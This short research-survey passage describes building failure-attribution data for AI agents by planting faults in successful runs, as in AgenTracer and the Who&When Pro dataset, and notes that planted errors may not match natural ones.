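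Researchers can avoid disputes over which step was wrong by planting the mistake themselves. *AgenTracer* (2025) inserts faults into successful runs, keeps the runs that then fail, and uses them to train a model to find the faulty step. Who&When Pro, a later dataset, has 12,326 labels from planted errors. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones, so a method that finds them could still miss errors that agents make on their own.
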